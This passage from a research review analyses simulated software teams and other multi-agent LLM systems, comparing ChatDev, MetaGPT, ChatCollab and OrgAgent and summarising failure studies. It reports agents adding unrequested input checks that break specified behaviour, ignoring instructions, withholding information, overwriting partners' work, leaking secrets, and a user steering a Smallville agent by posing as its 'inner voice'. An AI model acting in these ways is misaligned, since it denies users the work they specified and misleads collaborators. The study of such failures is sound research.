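Seven larger tasks, including a Snake game and a spreadsheet viewer, were a better test of teamwork. On a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs were also longer, at 251 lines compared with ChatDev's 78, and needed 0.83 rounds of human correction on average, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev.

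Hong and colleagues tested how much the roles helped on two tasks. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 and needed 10 rounds of correction. An engineer working with a product manager, an architect and a project manager scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 rounds. Teams of two and three fell in between, although one team of three scored no higher than the team of two.

In ChatDev's ablation, Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions but kept the workflow. Hong and colleagues instead removed whole agents, and with each agent a document and a step of the workflow. Their result suggests that planning before coding helped GPT-4, but a single agent that wrote all the same documents might have done equally well.

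### Two teams, two winners

The ChatDev and MetaGPT teams each found their own system clearly better. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. MetaGPT did better on the seven tasks that Hong and colleagues chose.

Several differences could explain this. Qian and colleagues used 1,200 requests with automatic scoring, while Hong and colleagues had people grade seven programs from each system. The studies also used different models, and GPT-3.5 may have been worse than GPT-4 at filling in MetaGPT's long, structured documents. Researchers also know how to get good results from their own system but may not know how to do so with a rival's.

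Klieger, Charitsis and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference between ChatDev and MetaGPT in *ChatCollab*. They asked each system at least ten times for a game of tic-tac-toe, with GPT-4 as the model. They credited ChatDev with all 17 functions on their list and MetaGPT with all but one, the handling of input that isn't a whole number. The task may be too easy to separate the systems, but the result suggests that neither of the large gaps reflects a general advantage of chatting over documents, or of documents over chatting.

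### Does the waterfall help?

It is hard to judge a workflow by comparing whole systems, because their prompts, roles and tools also differ. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) compares a waterfall team with a direct request to the same model. Each of its 100 tasks is to write a complete Python class, a group of related functions that share data. A class has 33 tests on average and passes only if all its functions pass their tests.

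The team has a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. The first two write documents, the developer writes the code, and the tester derives tests from the original request and runs them. The developer then has up to three rounds to repair the code. Shafin and colleagues also left out one stage at a time. The table shows how many of the 100 classes passed.

| Model | Direct request | Full waterfall | No requirements stage | No design stage | No testing stage |
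|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 | 32 | 29 | 31 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21 | 22 | 24 | 29 | 17 |

The full waterfall lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek by 14 classes each. If the runs were independent, a drop that large would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. Claude's score rose by one class, which is not meaningful by itself.

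Claude's direct answers also often lacked a class that the tests needed. Shafin and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found this fault in 49 of the 100 tasks, but only twice with the full waterfall. Of the 51 direct answers without the fault, 21 (41%) passed, compared with 22% for the waterfall. Those 51 tasks may have been easier than average, but the workflow seems to have helped Claude mostly by making sure that it delivered the required class. A check for missing classes would have taken much less computation than the full waterfall.

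To explain why careful planning made the code worse, Shafin and colleagues point to checks that nobody requested, such as rejecting an input that the original task allows. Failures of this kind rose from none to nine for GPT-4o mini, and from none to six for each of the other models. Some of these checks might be sensible in a real product, but they make the code fail tests that require exactly what the request describes.

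Another possible cause is the chain of documents. The developer writes code from the architect's design, the architect works from the requirements document, and only the requirements engineer and the tester start from the original request, so a detail lost early may never reach the developer. With GPT-4o mini, the number of classes that broke an explicit instruction rose from 2 to 12, which fits this explanation. But if the chain were the cause, removing a document from it should have helped, and doing so made little difference except when Claude worked without the design stage.

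Testing was more useful. Without it, DeepSeek passed 13 fewer classes and Claude 5 fewer than with the full workflow. GPT-4o mini was unaffected, perhaps because the tester's tests were often wrong or because the model could not use the reports.

The results of Shafin and colleagues support only part of their conclusion that the waterfall yields cleaner and more maintainable code. Their automatic code checker found fewer breaches of coding conventions in the waterfall's code with all three models. But the full waterfall reduced the rate of maintainability problems only with GPT-4o mini, by 3%, and increased it by 3% with DeepSeek and 5% with Claude. All three models are now old, and a stronger one might lose less in the handovers and also need them less.

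### Letting the model choose the workflow

A fixed order may suit some tasks and not others, so *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends ChatDev to choose an order for each task. Chen Qian, ChatDev's first author, is also an author of this paper. The model receives the request, an explanation of the available phases and some earlier workflows, and writes a new workflow, such as design, then coding, then testing. ChatDev carries out this workflow, and the program records whether the resulting software compiles, meaning that the computer can translate it into a form that runs.

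Models make mistakes here too. They may put testing before coding or invent a phase, such as "UsernameSet", that ChatDev does not have. The system therefore keeps a record of how often each workflow has succeeded:

success rate = successful runs / all runs

In an example from Lin and colleagues, coding followed by testing succeeds in 6 of 14 runs (43%), and adding a design phase raises this to 13 of 21 (62%). The system extracts the common pattern from the successful workflows and adds it as text to later prompts.

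A workflow could also fail a few times through bad luck and never get another chance. To prevent this, the system reruns some workflows, and it favours those that have rarely succeeded or that it has seldom tried:

priority = 1 − *Q*/*n* + √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *Q* is the number of successes, *n* the number of runs of this workflow and *N* the number of runs of all workflows. If the two workflows in the example were the only ones, *N* would be 35. Coding and testing would have a priority of 1.08 and the version with design 0.79, so the system would prioritise coding and testing for another try, even though it was less successful.

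Lin and colleagues report that the method made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better at generating workflows for five kinds of software. But the system learns only from whether the programs compile, so a workflow that reliably produces a simple program would score higher than one that produces an ambitious program but sometimes fails to compile, regardless of which the user would prefer.

### ChatCollab: agents that choose when to act

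ChatCollab removes the enforced order altogether. People and agents share one channel in Slack, a workplace chat program. Whenever something new happens, each agent decides whether to write a message, create a file or do nothing. Agents can see when a colleague is typing, and they pause for 3 to 15 seconds between decisions, partly to give people time to join in. A person can take over any role by joining the channel. In the main experiment, agents played a chief executive (Peter), a product manager (Boshen) and a developer (Isabelle), and a human played the client.

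The team still worked in a familiar order: questions to the client, then a requirements document, then code. In a log of its reasoning, the agent playing Isabelle noted that it was waiting for the document before starting to program. Isabelle's persona included an instruction to wait until the product manager had shared the document, and the team rules in the prompt repeated it, but Klieger and colleagues present the waiting as the agent's own decision rather than preset behaviour. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could follow a workflow written in plain English, without code to enforce it. It doesn't show whether agents would arrive at this order without instructions.

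A written workflow is easy to change. Klieger and colleagues added one sentence to the team rules to encourage a particular kind of contribution, then had GPT-4 Turbo categorize every message using a standard scheme for studying group discussions. A sentence encouraging agents to ask for opinions increased messages that gave or asked for opinions by 600%. A sentence about suggestions increased messages in the suggestions category by 375%.

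These percentages are less impressive than they sound because each condition had only three runs of about ten messages each. A rise of 375% could mean an increase from 4 messages to 19, and a rise of 600% an increase from 1 to 7. Still, the agents clearly responded to the instruction. Their roles also made a difference. The chief executive gave suggestions in 19% of its messages, compared with 11% for the product manager and under 5% for the developer.

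A ChatCollab run ended when the code existed and every agent had decided that it had nothing more to do. This rule needs no set phrase to end the run, but it depends on every agent's judgement, and a single agent that always finds something to add could keep the team busy indefinitely. The design also uses many model calls, because each new event can prompt every agent, including those with no reason to act. ChatCollab and ChatDev both met all the requirements in the tic-tac-toe comparison. ChatCollab's main advantage was that a person could take part at every step.

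### OrgAgent: a company hierarchy for other problems

By 2026 the company had become a general way to organise agents, even when there was no software to write. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, used one to answer questions about written passages. Their system has three layers:

- Governance: the chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer plan the work. They decide how many agents the question needs and which skills those agents should have.
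- Execution: a drafter writes an answer. For harder questions, a reviewer criticises it and a specialist helps with the difficult parts.
- Compliance: a chief solutions officer writes the final answer in the required form, and a chief compliance officer checks the format but not the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared this hierarchy with a flat team, in which nearly all the same agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds. The table shows the flat team's score out of 100, then the hierarchy's.

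| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue: combining facts from several passages | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| MuSR: reasoning about long stories | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0: finding an answer in a passage, if there is one | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |

The hierarchy did better than the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and processed between 46% and 79% less text, but it still processed much more than a single agent. On SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-5 mini, a single agent used 458 tokens (pieces of text) per question, the hierarchy 3,245 and the flat team 15,683.

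The largest gains are on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions can't be answered from the passage and the correct response is to say so. The flat team almost never did this, while the hierarchy declined to answer 19% to 37% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues attribute these refusals to the layers of checking, but the refusals explain only part of the gain. Even if nearly half the questions were unanswerable, the extra refusals would account for about 9 points of GPT-5 mini's 35-point gain.

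Some of the rest may come from shorter answers rather than better reasoning. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one and penalises extra words, so a ten-word sentence that contains a two-word correct answer scores only 33 out of 100. In the hierarchy, one agent is responsible for putting the final answer into the required form, while in the flat team the same agent takes part in the discussion like the others.

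The hierarchy's stopping rule is also a weakness. Each layer has a limit of between one and five rounds, and the program ends the discussion when the agents reach it, even if they have not agreed. Wang and colleagues warn that one agent's false claim can then go uncorrected, and that later agents may repeat and reinforce it despite the review and compliance steps.

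## Where simulated software teams fail, and whether the team helps

A designer can learn little from one uncorrected claim in one transcript about how often teams go wrong, or whether a different arrangement would prevent such failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and labelled the failures in them. The tasks included programming, mathematics and errands in simulated phone apps.

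### Fourteen kinds of failure

Six people began with 150 transcripts and no fixed list of failures. They noted what went wrong and grouped similar problems into kinds. Three labellers then worked through small batches separately, discussed their disagreements and sharpened the definitions. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

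The labellers reached a κ of 0.88, which would mean they agreed 94% of the time if chance agreement were 50%. The full collection was too large to read by hand, so a language model labelled it after agreeing with the human labels at a κ of 0.77. The frequencies below therefore come mostly from the model's labels. The κ between the human labellers also makes the labelling look more reliable than it is, because they had just settled the definitions together.

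| Group | Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
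| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the work (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | No check, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| | A wrong check | 9.1% |

Agents leaving their roles, the problem that shaped much of CAMEL's prompts, is now a minor problem. Agents have far more trouble stopping at the right time. They either miss the point where they should stop or stop before the work is done.

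A ChatDev run illustrates the first group. The researchers asked for a version of Wordle, a word-guessing game with a new word every day, and the team wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. When the researchers specified that there should be no fixed list, the team produced one again, along with new errors.

The second group includes a failed errand in the phone apps. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read the documentation, which listed a phone number as the username, but didn't pass this on. It tried the email address anyway and the login failed.

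In an example from the third group, ChatDev wrote a chess program, and its reviewer checked little more than whether the code would compile. Nobody tested the program by playing a game, so the finished version allowed illegal moves.

### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev without changing the model. In some runs, the chief product officer had ended a conversation with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements, so the first repair rewrote the roles to let only the senior agent end a discussion. The second changed the workflow's structure to a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or when it reached a limit on rounds.

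The original team succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%), the team with new roles on 11 (34.4%) and the team with the new structure on 13 (40.6%). If the runs were independent, a gap as wide as 8 to 13 would arise by chance about one time in five, so the changes probably helped, but the test is too small to be sure. Even the best team failed on 19 tasks. The changes barely affected the score on HumanEval, where each task is a short single function.

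### Is organisation the bottleneck?

Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how a system is organised and that better models alone will not remove them. Later papers state this more strongly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that 79% of the failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". It also reports that such systems fail 41% to 87% of the time "in production", but those rates come from benchmark runs.

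The 79% is presumably the sum of the first two groups, which now comes to 76.5%. It can't support the conclusion, because none of the 14 kinds of failure is simply a wrong fact or a wrong inference, so the taxonomy has no place to record that the model wasn't good enough. Some of the kinds also don't require a second agent. For example, agents acting against their own reasoning account for 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points assigned to misalignment between agents. The transcript also doesn't show whether the Wordle team kept writing fixed lists because of its workflow or because the model couldn't come up with another way to get a daily word.

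Controlled changes, such as the ChatDev repairs, are better evidence. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) provide another example in *MASIF*. They searched 1,828 transcripts, more than half of them from Cemri and colleagues' collection, for small local errors, such as a failed tool call or an invented detail. They found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Then they took failed runs, replaced a single faulty step with a corrected one and let the team continue from there. As a control, they restarted other copies from the same point with the error left in.

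| Team | Failed runs rescued, error left in | Failed runs rescued, error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MetaGPT | 1.0% | 47.2% |

Many failures depend on a single step that somebody could have caught, but colleagues rarely did. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 34.6% of cases, while a managing agent dealt with 9.8% of the errors and another ordinary team member repaired 1.4%. These figures weaken the case for a team whose members check one another.

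But the same experiment also supports the opposite view, because one step from a stronger model saved a large share of the runs without any change to the workflow. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while the two teams' runs came largely from Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model. The tasks were also multiple-choice questions, so a good correction may sometimes have nearly supplied the answer.

Cemri and colleagues' comparisons show that the model also matters. MetaGPT produced fewer failures of the first group with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the same roles and documents. The effects of organisation and model ability are hard to separate because a workflow that one model follows easily may be too difficult for another.

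Two teams with different structures usually also differ in what their agents read, a problem that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take from earlier work by Ao and colleagues. If one team has more tool calls or longer transcripts, its advantage may come from the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template under five arrangements and had it forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A hundred questions is too few to rule out modest effects, but organisation did not make as much difference as a figure of 79% would suggest.

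### One agent in every role

If all the members of a team are the same model, it isn't obvious why there should be several of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that a single agent can reproduce a workflow that calls one model repeatedly with different role prompts. The agent keeps one conversation going and receives the same prompts in turn, first the architect's, then the programmer's, then the tester's. At each step the model reads the same history and instructions as it would in the team, so the possible replies and their probabilities are identical. This holds if tools behave predictably, the choice of the next role depends only on what is already in the conversation, and the model samples its words by the same method in both setups.

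The single agent needs less computation because it can reuse its processed version of the earlier text, while separate agents have to read it all again. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens, separate agents process 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens, and the single agent processes 10,000.

In tests on programming, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, mostly with GPT-4o mini, the single agent performed about as well as the teams it imitated and cost less. The single agent still follows the team's workflow, only without a separate agent for each role, so these results don't show that the workflow is worthless. The argument also assumes that every role sees the whole conversation, but ChatDev deliberately passes on only conclusions, and a reviewer who hasn't read the programmer's explanations might judge the code more independently. The argument doesn't cover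 teams of different models, which can differ in knowledge.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one code base and gave them the same inputs, settings and scoring. These are averages over ten benchmarks for some of the general-purpose methods:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| One answer, reasoning step by step | 61.1 | 62.6 |
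| Several answers from one model, most common one wins | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Debate between agents | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| AgentVerse, which picks roles to suit the task | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| AutoGen, a conversation between agents | 53.8 | 57.6 |

Debate beat a direct answer by 3.5 points with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen. Asking one model several times and taking the most common answer achieved most of that gain without any conversation. AutoGen did worse than a direct answer with both models.

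Some failures that look like poor teamwork are formatting errors. A program that expects an agent's reply in a set layout may be unable to use a correct reply laid out differently. With a small Qwen model, such errors made up between 22% and 57% of AgentVerse's failures. Scoring can also make a team look worse than it is. On a mathematics benchmark, AgentVerse scored 79.0 when a language model compared the meaning of each answer with the correct one, but 25.6 under a rule that matched text. Human checks agreed with the language model's scoring over 98% of the time and with the best text-matching rule only 65% of the time.

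Whether extra agents help seems to depend on how good the model already is. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams added less once the single agent was doing well, and coordination hindered them on tasks that needed many tools. Errors spread more in teams without a central checker. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of one to seven agents working at a computer's command line, reports that more agents helped only above a minimum level of model ability, and that moderately complex teams did best. Across repeated runs, no configuration consistently solved even half of the tasks it had solved at least once, so a single comparison between two teams may be weak evidence about either.

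### Two programmers, one codebase

All these teams work on one task together, but programmers more often work at the same time on different parts of the same program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each receive a feature to add. They work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In one task, the first agent changes how a library saves images while the second adds backups to the same saving process. The features are compatible, but one agent has to ask where the other's code will go.

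Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, around half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered or sent messages too late to be useful. Some agreed on a plan and then didn't follow it, and others overwrote a partner's work, believing the two versions would merge cleanly.

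The single agent had more information than either member of a pair, because it read both descriptions and knew what it had already written. Each member of a pair saw only its own feature. But they could have shared the missing facts in one message, and a competent pair would have done so. A few pairs did, by dividing up the files or negotiating who would change what. Both models have since had several successors, so the 25% describes agents of late 2025. It does show that writing each feature was not the main obstacle for those agents, and it is probably the best evidence for Cemri and colleagues' view.

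### Experts and compromise

A team of different models should have the most to gain from discussion, because one member may know what the others don't. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models without assigned roles hold a four-round discussion, then took a majority vote. The benchmark teams used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions per test.

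| Test | Team | Team told who is strongest on each question | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when they know who the expert is. But those figures compare the first column with the last, so they describe teams that had not been told who the expert was. The last column is also a demanding standard, because it assumes a team that always picks out the member with the right answer, even one that guessed. The uninformed team scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests and was clearly worse only on MATH-500. The informed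 team beat the best single model on four tests, though it had a hint that no real team would get.

Even the simpler interpretation counts against teams, because four models exchanged messages for four rounds and did no better than the best of them would have done alone.

A second set of tests, borrowed from research on human groups and run with the older models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, partly explains this. In one, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent knows the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. In one transcript, that agent says a heating unit should not move up the list because the crew is on the sunlit side and the spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent says these are valid points and proposes eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more like this fell further behind their expert (a correlation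 of 0.55 in the moon task), and teams of eight did worse than teams of two. ChatDev's executives similarly never objected to a proposal.

Researchers also use such teams to test whether one harmful member can mislead the rest.

### The failures that remain in 2026

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a new taxonomy of these failures. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks as debates between agents and studied 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran on models with freely downloadable weights, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks involved writing code, but Pitre and colleagues point out that the collection contains no software teams working through shared files, so it can extend Cemri and colleagues' findings but not update them.

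The most common problem was failed recovery, in which the group had a chance to correct a mistake and didn't. It occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates, but this is nearly true by definition, since a debate that recovers usually ends with the right answer. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. The rates below leave out the coding tasks.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
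|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too soon | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking with a wrong reading of the question | 8% | 60% |

Even among the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, but the failed groups more often settled on an answer early and kept it. The labeller knew which debates had failed but not how the successful ones had ended, so it may have looked harder for group problems in the failures. But a general bias toward finding problems should also have raised the rate of reasoning mistakes in the failed debates.

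Much of the damage happened in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. A wrong majority stayed wrong about twice as often as it recovered (40.6% of debates against 20.7%). An agent that was right when its group was wrong changed the result in 5.8% of debates and gave way or lost in 13.5%. The moon crew compromised in the same way, but these debates used newer models and had no designated expert.

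Pitre and colleagues also varied one part of the design at a time on the same questions. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth between answers but did not make them right more often. Letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two question-answering tests from 74.6% to 36.4%. None of the changes to size, roles, hierarchy or model significantly altered how often groups agreed too soon or ignored a correction.

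Other failures on the 2025 list may be easier to prevent by design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that have different owners and keep private information, finds that three of the 14 kinds (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) depend on a shared process. According to the paper, they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Together they made up 20.7% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. But separate contexts cause other problems, as in *CooperBench*, where neither of the paired programmers knew what the other was writing.

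Premature agreement is harder to remove, but it may be possible to predict. Pitre and colleagues trained a small program to warn of it one round ahead, using only the pattern of answers, such as how split the group was and who had switched. The program was correct in 66% of debates, compared with 56% for one that never gave a warning. They suggest that a warning could trigger a check of the evidence before the group votes, but they have not yet tested whether this would change the answer.

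## What a fixed topic and goal do to agents' behaviour

How the groups were organised made little difference to premature agreement in Pitre and colleagues' debates, so that habit probably comes from the models. Much else that agents do in simulated job fairs, lessons and software companies comes from the designers' choices. Anyone who wants to learn about agents from a transcript has to separate the models' habits from those choices.

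A model writes each utterance by sampling from the continuations that its prompt makes likely:

utterance ~ P(text | persona, memory, setting, conversation so far, instruction)

The persona and the setting usually stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the conversation grows with every turn and the memory changes now and then. A goal written into the persona or setting therefore influences every line the agent produces, and small effects add up. As an invented example, suppose that an agent with no set topic changes the subject in 10% of its turns, and that adding one sentence naming a topic lowers this to 1%. The chance of twenty turns without a change of subject then rises from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 82% (0.99²⁰). One sentence could thus make the same model look single-minded instead of scatterbrained.

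### The topic

*MetaAgents* describes the setting in one sentence, "You are at a job fair." Li and colleagues report that an agent with the identity of a human resources manager then writes that its goal is to "find individuals with strong technical skills and a collaborative mindset". They attribute the agent's more task-oriented thoughts to the combination of setting and identity.

The setting may influence the agents' behaviour less than their identities do. Each biography also includes a "Tasks" line, and product manager Yohan Henderson's is to interview with employers and find a job that matches his skills. A recruiter with a similar line might state a hiring goal in any setting. Placing Henderson at a wedding, with the same biography, would show how much the sentence about the fair contributes.

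In a cleaner comparison, Hoshino and colleagues changed only the setting of their matching experiments to a job market, and agents became slightly less truthful.

A single word in the description of a setting can sometimes change how agents behave. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien et al., 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents. Its college dorm has a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while another was using it. Nobody had told them to share it, but they assumed from the word "dorm" that it had room for several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do. The researchers suggested renaming it a "one-person bathroom".

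A fixed topic also affects how agents respond to interruptions. During SimClass's course on artificial intelligence, a student typed, "I want to eat steak." The inquisitive classmate replied that AI could be used in a robot chef that cooks steak to suit someone's taste and health, then steered the class back to the lesson. The teacher added a remark about smart kitchens.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a group behaviour they observed in their experiments, and they conclude that such teamwork keeps order better than a teacher's efforts alone. One exchange is too little evidence for that conclusion, and the agents' prompts already required most of the behaviour. Under those prompts, the inquisitive classmate may not ask questions unrelated to the lesson, the class clown may use humour but must avoid off-topic remarks, and the note taker must keep only the key points.

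### Roles and goals

A model playing a role can behave in ways it would condemn if asked. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Campedelli and colleagues that used language-model agents to simulate the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had volunteers play guards and prisoners. The personalities the researchers gave the agents affected how persuasive the agents were and whether antisocial behaviour appeared. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast this with the moral judgements models give when questioned, which generally reflect those of the average person.

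Abuse in such a prison has at least two possible explanations. An agent with power over another may misuse it, or the words "guard" and "prisoner" may lead the model to reproduce a story that is common in its training data, including in accounts of Zimbardo's own experiment. A simulation that kept the same powers but changed the names could help distinguish the two, for example by letting a librarian decide whether a reader may leave the reading room. If the abuse disappeared, the story would be the more likely cause.

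Goals are just as easy to change as roles. A user of Smallville can address an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the message as an order. John Lin, who runs the town's pharmacy, told a user posing as a reporter that he and his friends had agreed to vote for Sam Moore as mayor. When a user speaking as John's inner voice told him to run against Sam, John decided to stand, with no change to the model or his biography, and told his wife and son.

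An added question can have a similar effect without naming a goal. In GovSim, another 2024 simulation that van Duijn and colleagues describe, agents have to cooperate to reach a sustainable outcome. Most models failed because they didn't grasp how their actions would affect the group in the long run. More of them succeeded when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. The question pointed the agents towards what the researchers were measuring, though it didn't tell them what to choose. So the finding that most models fail to cooperate may not hold for other models or prompts.

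Giving agents a goal makes them more likely to act on it but doesn't guarantee that they will. SOTOPIA is a set of 90 social scenarios with 40 characters, who have their own personalities, relationships and secrets. All the models in the original study sometimes gave away secrets or broke social norms. The Wordle team in Cemri and colleagues' collection produced a fixed word list right after the researchers had forbidden one.

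### Speaking order, scoring and stopping

The other choices that designers fix in advance leave fewer traces in the text of a prompt, so they are easier to overlook.

A speaking order determines who can object. ChatDev lets two agents at a time discuss one task, so a tester with doubts about the design can't raise them while the executives are still deciding. Smallville has no speaking order. When one agent notices another, the harness prompts the model with a description of what the agent has seen and a summary of its relevant memories, and the model chooses whether the agent reacts. If the agent reacts by talking, the harness generates a dialogue that lasts until one of the two ends it.

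The map of the town still partly determines who gets to speak, as a controller would. Isabella Rodriguez works at Hobbs Cafe, where many agents at first chose to have lunch, so she has more chances to start a conversation than an agent who spends the day painting at home, whatever their personalities.

Agents usually can't see the success criterion, but it can still affect them because designers rewrite the prompts until the runs come out well. CAMEL's prompts got their rules against role flipping this way. In other systems, the criterion affects the agents directly. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the designers of Evolutionary Agent choose a set of starting norms and a direction in which the norms should develop. Agents that conform better are more likely to reproduce, so their strategies spread until new norms settle in the population, without the designers intervening at every step.

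The stopping rule determines which behaviour has time to appear. Agents in CAMEL rarely flipped roles in the first six messages, so a six-message limit would have hidden nearly all the flips. A stopping rule can also favour one kind of ending. ChatDev's executives have a phrase for ending a conversation in agreement but none for ending it in disagreement, which may partly explain why they readily accept every proposal.

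### How much of Smallville's party the designers planned

Smallville is a useful comparison because its agents have no product to deliver and nobody to hire. Each starts with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships, which the program splits into separate memories. For example, John Lin loves his family, thinks Sam Moore is kind, and likes discussing politics with a colleague. The comparison is a little fairer because all Smallville's agents run on gpt-3.5-turbo, the same model used in the job fair.

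The town is best known for a Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited friends and customers, and spent the afternoon before the party decorating the cafe with help from her friend Maria. That night Maria invited Klaus, her secret crush. On 14 February, five guests, including Maria and Klaus, came to the cafe at 5 p.m.

Accounts of the party differ on how much the designers supplied. The abstract of *Generative Agents* says the agents started with "only a single user-specified notion", that one of them wanted to throw a party. *Computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says the researchers gave the agents short biographies and "let them loose", though it also mentions that they suggested the party to one character. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes the party among behaviours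 that are "not pre-programmed".

In "Generative Agents", Park and colleagues gave the agent Isabella the intention to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and they wrote another agent Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. The designers therefore supplied the event, its place and time, and the motive for the only romantic invitation the paper describes.

The researchers did not decide which agents would hear about Isabella's party or attend it. At the end of two simulated days, they asked all 25 agents whether they knew about it. Twelve besides Isabella did, and the researchers found the conversation in which each had learned of it. Seven of the twelve did not go. Three of these said they had other commitments, including a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Another agent, Tom, remembered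 that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure there was a party.

These failures are good evidence that the program did not force the outcome. A scripted event would probably not have had more than half of its guests fail to attend, or included an appointment for Tom when he couldn't confirm that the event was happening.

Park and colleagues also planted the news that Sam was running for mayor, which reached seven other agents in the same two days. News of the party may have spread further because planning a party involves inviting people, while a candidate can keep quiet, or because Isabella meets more people at work. We can't distinguish these explanations from one run. Of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 agents, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to about 222.

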